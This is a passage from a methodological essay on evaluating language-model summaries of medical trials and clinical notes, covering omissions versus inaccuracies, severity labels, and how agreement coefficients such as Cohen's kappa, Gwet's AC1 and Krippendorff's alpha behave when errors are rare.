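| Study phase | 54.5% | 97.1% |
| Blinding | 59.7% | 92.2% |
| Comparison groups | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Primary outcome | 84.4% | 92.7% |
| Population | 91.7% | 97.9% |

The engineered prompt brought the biggest gains in details that are easy to leave out, which suggests that it mainly fixed omissions. The figures don't show whether it did, because a detail counted as accurate only if it was both present and correct. With the baseline prompt, 53 of the 96 summaries failed on sample size. Most of them probably omitted the number, as GPT-3 often did in the 2023 evaluation, but some may have given a wrong one. The difference matters more for the 14 that still failed with the engineered prompt,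 because a doctor can look up a missing number but has no reason to question a wrong one.

Zorcic and colleagues later checked another 30 summaries, written in September and October 2025, for hallucinations, which they defined as fabricated, incorrect or unsupported statements. They found two in the comparators, one in the sample sizes, one in the primary outcomes and none in the populations or interventions. If a summary left out a detail that the abstract contained, the annotator marked that detail "not applicable". The published results don't include the number of these omissions.

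The low rates are hard to interpret because they don't count omissions. One wrong sample size in 30 summaries is an error rate of 3.3%. If ten of the 30 had given no sample size, the reported rate would still have been 3.3%, although 5% of the stated sample sizes would have been wrong. The earlier check combined omissions with errors and the later one counted only errors, but they covered different summaries, so subtracting one rate from the other wouldn't show how many details were missing.

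Asking a model for accuracy in general terms may not help. The prompt to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. ChatGPT-4o generalised more often with this prompt, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet generalised less often, with 24 generalised conclusions in 100 summaries instead of 31. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one.

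Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, worked better. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers could make models report findings in the past tense. Neither change would do much to stop a summary from omitting the sample size.

*From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it scored the same health summaries for both unfaithful content and omissions. Three models wrote 4,500 summaries, some with a basic prompt, some with added constraints, and some with constraints and retrieved explanatory material. The average rate of unfaithful content fell from 0.242 with the basic prompt to 0.178 with constraints and retrieved material, a reduction of 26.4%. Omissions fell only modestly overall and rose for one model,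 Phi-4-mini. The summaries described health records rather than trials, but the result supports the claim that a remedy for one fault may do little to reduce the other.

*Faithful by Design* also tried retrieval, using a database of links between medical publications. An automatic faithfulness score rose by 0.013, a statistically significant but very small increase. The scoring model tests whether the source supports what the summary contains, so it is poorly suited to showing whether retrieval also reduced omissions.

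Fixing one fault can also introduce the other. Deleting a false comparator leaves the summary without one. A prompt that demands a comparator may lead a model to invent one for a study that had none. This is presumably why Zorcic and colleagues told their model to leave out anything the abstract did not report. A developer who tracks only one of the faults could easily make the other worse.

### What a short summary has to leave out

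Readers sometimes want a summary to omit details. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* evaluated summaries of phone calls about transferring heart attack patients to another hospital. The raters commented on missing details more often than on inaccuracies, but they also praised the summaries for filtering out unimportant parts of the conversation. Several times, the model reported that a patient had received a drug when the referring doctor had only considered it or had it ready. Unlike the omission of unimportant details, these errors do not help the reader.

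However, the need for brevity is a less direct reason to count underspecification separately from inaccuracy than it seems. If a summary for patients rightly omits the dose, the omission is not a fault. To allow for brevity, evaluators first need a list of required details suited to the reader and the length of the summary.

One good reason to count omissions separately from errors is that the list of required details can shrink with the length of the summary, while the standard of accuracy stays the same. In 30 words, a writer might reasonably drop the 26 weeks or the stage of kidney disease, but writing "metformin" instead of "placebo" is an error at any length. If an evaluator adds omissions and errors together, a shorter summary may score worse only because the annotators used a list meant for longer ones.

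A similar problem arises with additions. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, split summaries of cancer research into separate facts. Five language models then checked each fact against the title and abstract of the summarized paper, and a fact counted as a hallucination if at least three models found no support for it. By this measure, 40.6% of the facts in plain-language summaries by human authors counted as hallucinations, compared with 9.6% in technical summaries by language models.

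Stenzl and colleagues think that much of the gap comes from context that the human authors added for lay readers. The texts also came from different collections and served different readers, so the gap doesn't show that the human authors were four times as unreliable. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) makes the same point about summarisation research in general. Content from outside the source is more often deliberate context when people add it and more often fabrication when models do, so a single hallucination count puts human writers at a disadvantage.

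### What a merged score hides

The four-point scale that Joseph and colleagues used merges vagueness with slight inaccuracy and ranks a missing element below a severely wrong one. Suppose two models each write ten summaries of the drug A trial, and an annotator rates how each summary describes the population:

| Population in the summary | Rating | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 4 | 6 | 6 |
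| "Older adults with type 2 diabetes and kidney disease" (vague) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "Adults aged 60 or over with type 2 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease" (slightly wrong) | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| "Adults aged 65 or over with type 1 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease" (severely wrong) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Not mentioned | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average rating** | | **3.4** | **3.4** |

Model Y made false statements about the population in four summaries out of ten. When omissions and inaccuracies are counted separately, model Y has four inaccuracies and no omissions, while model X has four omissions and no inaccuracies.

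The order of the lowest ratings creates another problem. If model Y's developers made it omit the population from the two summaries where it wrongly wrote "type 1 diabetes", they would halve the number of false descriptions, but the average rating would fall from 3.4 to 3.2. A developer who used the average as a target would therefore have a reason to leave the errors in.

The scale makes more sense as a measure of how much a reader learns about the trial. Someone who reads the summary that says "type 1 diabetes" still learns the participants' ages and the state of their kidneys, which they wouldn't learn from a summary that left out the population. Joseph and colleagues also had annotators write a reason for every rating, so readers can distinguish vague from wrong by checking the reasons, but not from the average ratings. GPT-4's average of 3.12 for populations probably reflects gaps more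 than errors, since Joseph and colleagues single out overgeneralisation and omission in their discussion, but errors could produce the same average.

Stenzl and colleagues merged their labels in the opposite direction, counting "Fact partly ok" as "Fact ok", because they wanted to know whether a reader could trust each fact. To test the panel of models, human experts had labelled a sample of facts as "Fact ok", "Fact partly ok", "Hallucination" or "Nonsense", or said that they couldn't judge. An expert might well choose "Fact partly ok" for "adults aged 60 or over" in a summary of the drug A trial, and the description would count as correct. The same description would lose one point out of four on Joseph and colleagues' scale, and Otmakhova and colleagues would count it as a factual error. Error rates from these three studies are therefore not comparable, even where the annotators would agree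 about what was wrong.

A single error rate can hide the kinds of error behind it. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* tested GPT-4 on the records of 100 emergency visits. Of its summaries, 33% had no errors, 10% contained inaccuracies, 42% contained hallucinations and 47% had omissions. Most of the hallucinations involved either details that the hospital had removed from the notes to protect patients' identities, or invented advice about follow-up care and when to return. A developer could address those causes directly, but could not identify them from the overall error rate of 67%.

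Separate labels do take longer to assign. Volunteers who answered Otmakhova and colleagues' yes/no questions needed about two minutes per summary. Shaib and colleagues' annotators took 15 to 20 minutes per trial, although they judged two summaries each time and answered many more questions. Experts may also find omissions harder to agree on. Stenzl and colleagues altered two of three versions of a summary so that they lacked important information or contained irrelevant details, then asked experts to rank all three by relevance. The experts agreed on only 40% of the rankings.

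Even so, separate labels preserve more information. The strict yes/no rate can be calculated from them by counting a summary as correct only if it has no fault of either kind, but the separate rates can't be recovered from a merged one. A yes/no answer is enough when the only decision is whether to publish a summary without further review, but a research team that wants others to use its data should record the faults separately and merge them later if needed.

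### Severity as a second label

Part of the appeal of merged scales is that they reflect how bad a fault is. Annotators can record that with a second label, so that severity doesn't depend on whether the fault is an omission or an inaccuracy. All four combinations can occur in summaries of the drug A trial:

| | Minor | Major |
|---|---|---|
| **Omission** | No mention of the 26 weeks, in a summary for patients | No mention of kidney disease, in a summary for prescribers |
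| **Inaccuracy** | "310 people" instead of 312 | "Metformin" instead of placebo |

In 2023, Shaib and colleagues asked separate questions about whether errors and omissions were minor or major. But their question about omissions excluded the population, intervention and outcome, so they did not record the severity of a missing population.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) took the idea further for clinical notes in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, classifying errors by type and assessing their potential for harm separately. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That is roughly 84 sentences out of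 about 190, so treating every hallucination as dangerous would have more than doubled the count of dangerous ones.

A hospital in Japan applied the same division into major and minor errors to discharge summaries for rehabilitation patients. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, the report on that project, lists 19 hallucinations. Five of the six fabrications were major, compared with five of the 12 errors of context. The only omission, in the section on a stroke patient's other illnesses, was also major. These numbers are too small to show that fabrications are usually worse, but they do show that not every omission is minor.

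Other studies of medical notes also separate an error's type from its severity. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* counted errors of each type in consultation summaries and rated their severity with a separate Impact Score. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, the published version of the emergency study, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. This makes the 67% of summaries with some fault seem much less alarming, though a low average can still include a few dangerous errors.

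Most evaluations have no such information. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the clinical harm that a model's errors might cause. Severity, like the choice of required details, depends on the reader, so annotators need to know who the reader is before they rate it.

A severity label doesn't fully answer Otmakhova and colleagues' worry about small errors, because they were concerned with whether a reader would notice the mistake. Safety engineers can account for this with failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). They list the ways something can go wrong and rank each by how likely it is and how serious the consequences would be. Some versions also rate how easily someone would detect the failure. In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues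 (2026) developed an FMECA framework for machine-written clinical text.

The same approach would suit summaries of trials. If a summary reported that drug A lowered HbA1c by 6 percentage points instead of 0.6, the error would be serious, but most diabetes specialists would notice that the figure was implausible. Replacing "placebo" with "metformin" would also be serious, but it would be hard to detect because a trial comparing a new diabetes drug with metformin would be ordinary.

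## How agreement between annotators is measured

Separate labels for missing, underspecified and inaccurate elements are worth recording only if two annotators who read the same summary would usually choose the same label. To measure this, researchers have two or more people independently label some of the same summaries, then calculate how much they agree. Some of that agreement will be due to chance, and statisticians disagree about how much, so the same set of labels can score 0.29 on one standard coefficient and 0.91 on another.

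### Five measures and what they assume about chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that both annotators labeled the same way. It does not correct for chance agreement, so two people who chose between two labels by tossing coins would score about 0.5.

Most other measures subtract the agreement that chance would produce. If A is raw agreement and C is chance agreement, the corrected figure is (A − C) / (1 − C). It is 1 when the annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Many coefficients have this form and differ in how they estimate C (*Multi-Label Agreement*, 2026).

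- **Cohen's kappa** assumes that each annotator guesses at their own usual rates. For each label, multiply the share of items to which the first annotator gave it by the share to which the second did. C is the sum of these products.
- **Randolph's free-marginal kappa** assumes that a guess is equally likely to be any of the k available labels, so C = 1/k. Joseph and colleagues used it because their annotators did not know in advance how many summaries would deserve each rating.
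- **Gwet's AC1** assumes that annotators guess only on some items, and that a guess is equally likely to be any label. It takes a lopsided set of labels as a sign that there was little guessing. If p is a label's share of all the labels given by both annotators, C is the sum of p(1 − p) over the labels, divided by k − 1.
- **Krippendorff's alpha** counts disagreements. It equals 1 − D/E, where D is the observed disagreement and E is the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the labels and dealt them out again in pairs. It also works with more than two annotators and with gaps in the data.

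Fleiss' kappa, which some studies use for larger groups of annotators, resembles Cohen's but pools everyone's labels before estimating chance.

Suppose two annotators check 100 summaries for errors in how they describe the population:

| | Second annotator: no error | Second annotator: error |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: no error** | 90 | 4 |
| **First annotator: error** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 summaries, and each of them marks six as erroneous. The five measures come out as follows:

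| Measure | Chance term | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | None | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | C = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887 | 0.29 |
| Randolph's kappa | C = 1/2 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | C = 0.94 × 0.06 + 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113 | 0.91 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | E = 2 × 188 × 12 / (200 × 199) = 0.113 | 0.29 |

Of the 200 labels the annotators gave, 188 were "no error" and 12 were "error". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a common rule of thumb that Cohen's kappa is acceptable above 0.6 and strong above 0.8. Someone who applied this rule to every coefficient would reject these annotations based on kappa and alpha but call them strong based on the other two.

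### Why rare errors pull the coefficients apart

If errors were as common as correct descriptions, the choice of coefficient would hardly matter. Suppose the annotators had agreed on 46 errors and 46 correct descriptions and disagreed on the other 8, with each annotator marking 4 of those as errors. Raw agreement would still be 0.92, and all four chance-corrected coefficients would be 0.84.

When errors are rare, two annotators who almost always answer "no error" will agree most of the time whether or not they read the summaries carefully. Cohen's kappa therefore estimates that they would agree on about 89 summaries in 100 by chance, so only three of their 92 agreements count as better than chance. Alpha estimates chance agreement in nearly the same way. AC1 uses the same labels but estimates chance agreement at only about 11 in 100. Randolph's kappa doesn't depend on how often the annotators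 used each label, but it does depend on how many labels the form offers. Adding two labels that nobody used would raise it from 0.84 to 0.89.

Which coefficient is more informative depends on what the labels are for. At least one annotator marked an error in ten of the 100 summaries, but both did in only two. For a project meant to find errors, that is poor agreement, and an AC1 of 0.91 does not reflect this. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites an objection by Vach and Gerke that AC1 uses a different model of chance from kappa, so it estimates something else and is not a corrected version of kappa.

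Kappa has a weakness too, in that a few items can change it a lot. If both annotators in the example had marked two of the errors that only one of them caught, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54, and AC1 from 0.91 to 0.93. A simulation study by Konstantinidis and colleagues, also cited in *Multi-Label Agreement*, found that AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. They recommend AC1 for small samples in which one label dominates.

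In extreme cases, kappa is almost uninformative. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, kappa fell to 0.000 on some subsets because one annotator had given every item the same label. If both annotators do so, kappa is undefined, as *ragR* (2026) notes, but AC1 can still be calculated.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, illustrated the problem with three people's ratings of the quality of 57 randomised trials. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, agreement between one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder was 0.565 by kappa and 0.757 by AC1. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale for describing kappa values, the first figure is "moderate" and the second "substantial". But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that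 AC1 and kappa values can't be compared, and that this scale is inappropriate for AC1.

AC1 corrects raw agreement for chance, but the two can be almost identical. In *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), doctors checked facts that language models had extracted from hospital discharge summaries. Most of the extractions were correct. For patients' medical histories, the doctors' raw agreement was 90.4% and AC1 was 90.1%.

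Agreement in the same study depends heavily on the unit counted. The 90.4% refers to single items, such as one past illness, but the two doctors agreed on every item in only 56% of the medical histories. Schwethelm and colleagues also counted "approve" and "ambiguous" as the same label when they calculated agreement. This matters most for drugs prescribed at discharge, where 24.2% of the judgements were "ambiguous", partly because one doctor routinely chose that label when the note did not give a drug's strength, while the others approved the extraction. Annotators choosing between "correct" and "underspecified" could easily differ in the same way, and merging the two labels would hide the disagreement.

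*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures for language research, notes that some recent studies with very uneven labels report AC1 alongside kappa. Publishing the table of counts would be even more useful, because readers could use it to calculate any of the coefficients. The counts also give the agreement on each label. In the example, the annotators gave 12 "error" labels between them, and four of those (33%) matched. Agreement on "no error" was 96%.

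### Published agreement on the four elements

*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) provides the largest set of agreement figures for separate elements. The summaries came from six systems trained to draw conclusions from the trials in Cochrane reviews. Annotators compared each summary with the review's own conclusion and answered eight questions. One was about fluency, and three were about whether the population, intervention and outcome were the same in both texts. The other four were about the direction of effect and the strength of the claim, judged separately in each text.

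The main answers for population, intervention and outcome were "yes", "partially", "no" and "not applicable". "Not applicable" meant that the summary did not mention the element. The form did not cover comparators. Two annotators with undergraduate training in biomedicine labelled the summaries after two rounds of practice on other summaries. Both annotators labelled the same 70 of the roughly 600 summaries.

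The table sets their results beside those of three studies described earlier:

| Study | Measure | Summaries labelled by more than one person | Population | Intervention | Comparator | Outcome | Combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues | Randolph's kappa | 15 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Cohen's kappa | 70 | 0.33 | 0.60 | – | 0.24 | – |
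| Wang and colleagues | Raw agreement | 70 | 0.56 | 0.77 | – | 0.36 | – |
| Shaib and colleagues | Cohen's kappa, averaged | Not given for the average | – | – | – | – | 0.59 |
| Otmakhova and colleagues | Gwet's AC1 | 40 | – | – | – | – | 0.80 |
| Otmakhova and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa | 40 | – | – | – | – | 0.66 |

Joseph and colleagues measured agreement on the last 15 summaries that both annotators rated, after the annotators had discussed their earlier disagreements. Shaib and colleagues report one average for all their annotators, so readers can't tell which elements the annotators disagreed on. Otmakhova and colleagues report agreement for the population, intervention and outcome together.

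The figures within a column of this table are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues report raw agreement and Joseph and colleagues report Randolph's kappa. Randolph's kappa depends only on raw agreement and the number of labels, so the figures from Wang and colleagues can be converted to it. With four labels, they become 0.41 for population, 0.69 for intervention and 0.15 for outcome. The conversion narrows the gap between the two studies for population and intervention, but widens it for outcome, from 0.36 to 0.45. Much of the remaining gap may reflect the task, since checking a summary against one abstract is different from comparing two conclusions about a body of research.

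Even within one study, kappa can be a poor guide to how often people agreed. Wang and colleagues' annotators agreed on fluency in 87% of cases (kappa 0.52) and on the direction of effect in the systems' summaries in 90% (kappa 0.78). Kappa was most likely lower for fluency because nearly all the summaries were fluent, so a great deal of agreement would be expected by chance.

Otmakhova and colleagues used AC1 to compare each of five outside annotators with the paper's first author, and Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement among all six. They preferred AC1 to Cohen's kappa because some of their categories had a strong majority label. The first author had drawn up the criteria, so the AC1 of 0.80 mainly measures how well other people could apply them as intended.

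The annotators agreed more closely on whether a summary was factually correct overall (AC1 0.93, Fleiss' kappa 0.86) than on its elements, direction or certainty individually. Few summaries were correct on all three, so two annotators could both reject a summary while disagreeing about what was wrong with it. High agreement on an overall verdict is therefore weak evidence that annotators can apply the separate categories.

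### Why interventions are easier to agree on

In both studies that report agreement by element, annotators agreed most about interventions. A trial's intervention usually has a name that annotators can look for. Under the critical descriptors that Joseph and colleagues used, the summary only has to distinguish the intervention from the comparator.

Annotators have to decide which parts of the population's description matter. One might accept "older people with diabetes" for the trial of drug A, while another might require the summary to mention kidney disease too. They may also disagree about what a reader can infer, as when GPT-4 called smokers only "people".

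Annotators may also disagree about which outcomes to judge, since reviews often draw several conclusions. If an expert conclusion covers blood sugar, weight and side effects but the summary mentions only blood sugar, one annotator may answer "yes" because the main outcome matches, and another may answer "partially" because two outcomes are missing.

Wang and colleagues write that most disagreements were between similar answers, such as "yes" and "partially", but their figures support this only for interventions. Merging those two answers raised agreement on interventions from 77% to 90%, which removed more than half the disagreements. Agreement on populations rose from 56% to 64%. Agreement on outcomes rose from 36% to 44%, which removed only about one disagreement in eight. The remaining disagreements about outcomes must involve "no" or "not applicable", so the annotators often disagreed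 about whether the summary had the right outcome, or any outcome at all.

For outcomes, a kappa of 0.24 with raw agreement of 0.36 implies chance agreement of about 0.16. If two annotators use four labels at the same rates as each other, chance agreement can't be lower than 0.25. One annotator must therefore have favoured certain labels more than the other did, perhaps by being stricter about partial matches. This would be easier to fix than carelessness, because a clearer instruction can correct a consistent difference.

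Agreement depends on the text as well as the question. When the same annotators labeled the strength of the claim, their kappa was 0.30 for the experts' conclusions and 0.77 for the systems' summaries. The systems relied heavily on stock phrases, which are easy to label. One used "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" in 65% of its summaries. Newer models write more varied prose, so their claims may be about as hard to classify as the experts'.

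### What 15 summaries can establish

Each of Joseph and colleagues' agreement coefficients is based on only 15 summaries, so it is less precise than it looks. They don't report the counts behind the coefficients, but these can be inferred. The coefficients are consistent with annotators agreeing on 10 of the 15 populations, 13 interventions, 12 comparators and 11 outcomes. This assumes the calculation used four labels for population and comparator but three for intervention and outcome, probably because nobody used the fourth label for those two. With four labels for every element, the same counts would instead give 0.82 for intervention and 0.64 for outcome.

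For the population, the calculation is (10/15 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4) = 0.56. The 95% confidence interval for an agreement rate of 10 in 15 is about 42% to 85%, which gives a coefficient of roughly 0.22 to 0.80. At the bottom of that range, the population ratings would be of little use, and at the top their agreement would match the published figure for interventions. The interval for interventions, about 0.43 to 0.94, covers much of the same range, and the difference between the two elements is due to three summaries.

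The 70 summaries from Wang and colleagues are stronger evidence. The 95% intervals for raw agreement don't overlap, at about 66% to 85% for interventions and 25% to 47% for outcomes. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because 60 of the 70 summaries came from only ten reviews, so one review with a confusing outcome could have caused disagreement on up to six summaries. Still, the gap between interventions and outcomes is too large to dismiss, while the gap between interventions and populations is less certain.

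Studies in other parts of medicine often fix the number of cases in advance. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how specialists read scans of artificial hips and knees, calculated that 59 cases were needed to test whether agreement differed from a kappa of 0.50. Estimating a coefficient precisely takes more cases. Two annotators would both have to rate about 150 summaries to measure Joseph and colleagues' coefficient for population to within 0.1.

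### Weighted coefficients and the place of "underspecified"

All the figures above weight every disagreement equally. On Joseph and colleagues' four-point scale, a 4 and a 3 from two annotators lower agreement as much as a 4 and a 1. Weighted coefficients give partial credit when the ratings are close. *PrivDev* (2026) uses AC2, the weighted version of AC1, with quadratic weights. The credit is 1 − (d/m)², where d is the difference between the two ratings and m is the largest possible difference on the scale. On the four-point scale, a 4 and a 3 get 1 − (1/3)² = 0.89, a 4 and a 2 get 0.56, and a 4 and a 1 get 0.

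This works only if the labels have an agreed order. Four of the answers on Shaib and colleagues' form run in order from "not mentioned" to "accurate", but "underspecified" has no obvious place among them. For the drug A trial, the description "patients" is not false but gives almost no information. "Adults aged 60 or over with type 2 diabetes and stage 3 kidney disease" is much more informative, but the age is wrong. Someone concerned with safety might prefer the first description, while someone who wants information might prefer the second.

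The order of the labels affects the agreement score. Suppose one annotator labels a population "correct" and the other labels it "underspecified". If the order is missing, inaccurate, underspecified, correct, the pair receives a credit of 0.89. If "underspecified" and "inaccurate" are swapped, the same pair receives 0.56. A project could therefore raise its published agreement just by choosing an order that places the labels its annotators most often disagree on next to each other.

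Joseph and colleagues avoid the problem only by merging vague and slightly inaccurate descriptions into one label. A project that keeps the labels separate can use an unweighted coefficient for the type of fault and a weighted one for its severity, since minor and major faults have an order.

### Near-perfect agreement in PERCS

Salvi and colleagues report the highest published agreement, between the two physicians who corrected the summaries in *PERCS*. The physicians first practised on 32 summaries in two rounds and settled their differences over what each label meant. They then labelled errors in another 40 summaries, sentence by sentence, using 11 error types, including omission, contradiction and hallucination. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.992 across all 420 sentences, and ranged from 0.986 to 0.998 across the four kinds of reader the summaries were written for.

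Rare errors lower alpha, so they can't explain these values. If both physicians had found the same five errors in the 137 sentences written for laypeople, and only one of them had found a sixth, that one disagreement would have lowered alpha to about 0.91.

The published alpha for those sentences, 0.995, can't come from giving each sentence one label and counting matches. With no disagreements, alpha would be 1, and with a single disagreement among the 137 sentences, it could be at most 0.993. Salvi and colleagues may, for instance, have treated each of the 11 error types as a separate yes-or-no decision. That would give about 1,500 decisions, so one disagreement would lower alpha much less. They do not report their method or how often each type of error occurred.

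It is also unclear what sentence labels can show about omissions, because a comparator that the summary never mentions, unlike an inaccurate dose, isn't in any particular sentence. Two physicians could notice the same omission and attach it to different sentences, or agree on every sentence because neither noticed it. The alphas are good evidence that two physicians who have trained together can mark visible errors consistently, but much weaker evidence about whether they would agree that an element is missing or underspecified.

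Salvi and colleagues also had two readers of each kind rate 50 of the corrected summaries from 1 to 5. Laypeople gave an average of 5.0 for faithfulness, with an alpha of 1.0. If every rating was a 5, the observed and expected disagreement are both zero, so alpha is strictly undefined and the 1.0 is only a convention. Laypeople gave an average of 4.98 for avoiding jargon, again with an alpha of 1.0. This is possible only if both readers gave a 4 to the same summary and a 5 to the other 49. If they had given their 4s to different summaries, the average would have been the same but alpha would have been about −0.01.

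## How annotation can be made more consistent and complete

Two annotators can agree on every label and still be wrong. Suppose a summary of the drug A trial gives the comparator as metformin instead of placebo, and both annotators, reading quickly, mark it as correct. They agree but have missed an error. If both then mark "312 people" as an error because neither could find the number in the abstract, they agree again and have missed nothing, but the label is wrong. A project therefore needs agreement, accuracy (the labels are right) and completeness (the annotators find all the faults).

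Researchers pay most attention to agreement between annotators, probably because they can measure it without knowing the right answers. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey of the field, points out that low agreement can be a sign of a poorly defined task, but it also reports the view that researchers should not necessarily maximize agreement. Annotators can agree more often just by adopting the same habit, such as accepting any mention of age as an adequate description of the population.

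### Training that raises agreement more than accuracy

The best evidence that agreement and accuracy can differ comes from a small randomised experiment on people who judge trial reports. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability of the Cochrane risk*, da Costa, Beckett and colleagues (2017) recruited four doctoral students in physical therapy who had never assessed a trial's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design distorted its results. All four heard the same one-hour lecture. Two, chosen at random, also received detailed written rules and practised on ten articles, which an experienced rater discussed with them. Their training took about eight hours. Each student then assessed 56 trials of treatments for knee osteoarthritis on six questions, and two experienced raters assessed the same trials as a reference.

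| | Minimal training | Intensive training |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between the two students | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| Kappa between the students' consensus and the experienced raters | 0.10 to 0.81 | 0.41 to 0.90 |

The ranges cover the six questions. Intensive training made the students agree almost completely with each other, but much less with the experienced raters. The trained pair had a kappa of 1.00 with each other and 0.41 with the experts' reference answers on whether the people measuring the outcomes knew who had received which treatment.

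The trained pair still matched the reference better than the other pair on all six questions, although the difference was statistically significant on only two. Each group had only one pair, so some of the difference may reflect the individuals. The experienced raters also used the same written rules as the trained students, and one of them had trained the students, so agreement with the reference partly measures how well the students learned one person's rules.

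### Discussion followed by fresh summaries

Joseph and colleagues describe in more detail than most how they improved agreement on the four elements of a trial. Their two medical students worked through these steps:

1. They practised on a pilot set, which is not part of the published collection.
2. Both rated the same 30 summaries. Agreement was low, so the researchers studied the disagreements and made the instructions clearer and more detailed.
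3. The students independently re-rated those 30 summaries and rated 30 more. Agreement improved, but they still disagreed substantially about populations and outcomes.
4. The researchers showed them the summaries from the second batch on which they had disagreed most, and asked them to reach a consensus on how to rate these.
5. The students independently re-rated their earlier summaries in the light of the discussion, then rated 15 new ones without discussing them.

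The table gives Randolph's kappa for all 75 summaries and for the last 15. The final two columns show how many summaries the students must have agreed on to produce those coefficients, inferred as in the previous section.

| Element | Kappa, all 75 | Kappa, last 15 | Agreed, first 60 | Agreed, last 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.47 | 0.56 | 35 (58%) | 10 (67%) |
| Intervention | 0.59 | 0.80 | 39 (65%) | 13 (87%) |
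| Comparator | 0.63 | 0.73 | 42 (70%) | 12 (80%) |
| Outcome | 0.56 | 0.60 | 39 (65%) | 11 (73%) |

Joseph and colleagues conclude that the discussion was effective, but chance could easily have produced the improvement in agreement on either populations or interventions. At the earlier rate, the students would have agreed on about nine of the last 15 populations instead of ten, and on about ten interventions instead of 13. The comparison slightly understates the improvement, because the last 15 summaries are also among the 75.

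There was also no control group. By the last 15 summaries, the students had received better instructions and practised on 60 others, and the last batch may have been easier. The students never discussed their ratings of the trials' findings, for which kappa was 0.47 across all 75 summaries. A separate kappa for those ratings in the last 15 would have given some idea of how much practice alone achieved, but the paper doesn't include one.

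It is also unclear whether the figures for all 75 use the students' original ratings or their revised ones. If they use the revised ratings, the students agreed less on summaries they had revisited after the discussion than on ones they had not seen before. That would be odd and would suggest the last batch was easier.

None of these figures measures accuracy, because nobody compared the ratings with an independent standard. In the nicotine vaccine example, one annotator lowered the rating because a summary said "people" had quit smoking without calling them smokers. If discussion had persuaded the other annotator to do the same, agreement would have risen, but both ratings would have been too strict.

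Testing agreement on new summaries is still the right design. If annotators have just settled their differences over a summary, their agreement on it doesn't show whether they would agree on the next one.

### Errors that annotators overlook

Completeness is harder to measure, because a project has no record of the errors that everyone missed. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) searched for errors a second time after the annotators had finished. They took 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases and split them into short sections. Twenty first-pass annotators, who were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers, marked sections that contained factual errors. The main analysis covers the 1,741 sections for which at least two people had judged the answer and all of them agreed that the section contained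 a factual claim.

Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict about 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15. Nearly all the agreement was on sections that both considered correct, and only 23% of their "error" labels matched. Annotators unanimously marked an error in just six sections.

The researchers then asked GPT-5 to check the same sections, and sent every section with some sign of an error to adjudication:

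| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass annotators disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 flagged an error | 389 |
| A prompt had asked the chatbot to insert an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
| First-pass annotators flagged an error that GPT-5 did not | 8 |
| Total | 834 |

General practitioners and trained fact-checkers adjudicated these sections separately. The practitioners found an error in 692 of them and the fact-checkers in 596. An individual first-pass annotator had caught only about 20% of the errors identified by either group. Most of the errors that annotators did mark were confirmed, 87% by the practitioners and 75% by the fact-checkers. GPT-5 found far more errors but missed some that the annotators had caught.

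The 20% figure probably makes the annotators look worse than they were. The practitioners knew that earlier reviewers had noticed problems. If they saw no error or were unsure, they read the reviewers' comments and judged the section again, "assuming the comments are correct". They recorded an error in 65% of their judgements before reading the comments and in another 20% afterwards, so the comments may have biased some of the later judgements. They could also count a false citation as a minor error, although annotators were instructed not to check citations in the first pass. However, the adjudicators usually didn't see errors that both the annotators and GPT-5 had missed, which makes the annotators look better.

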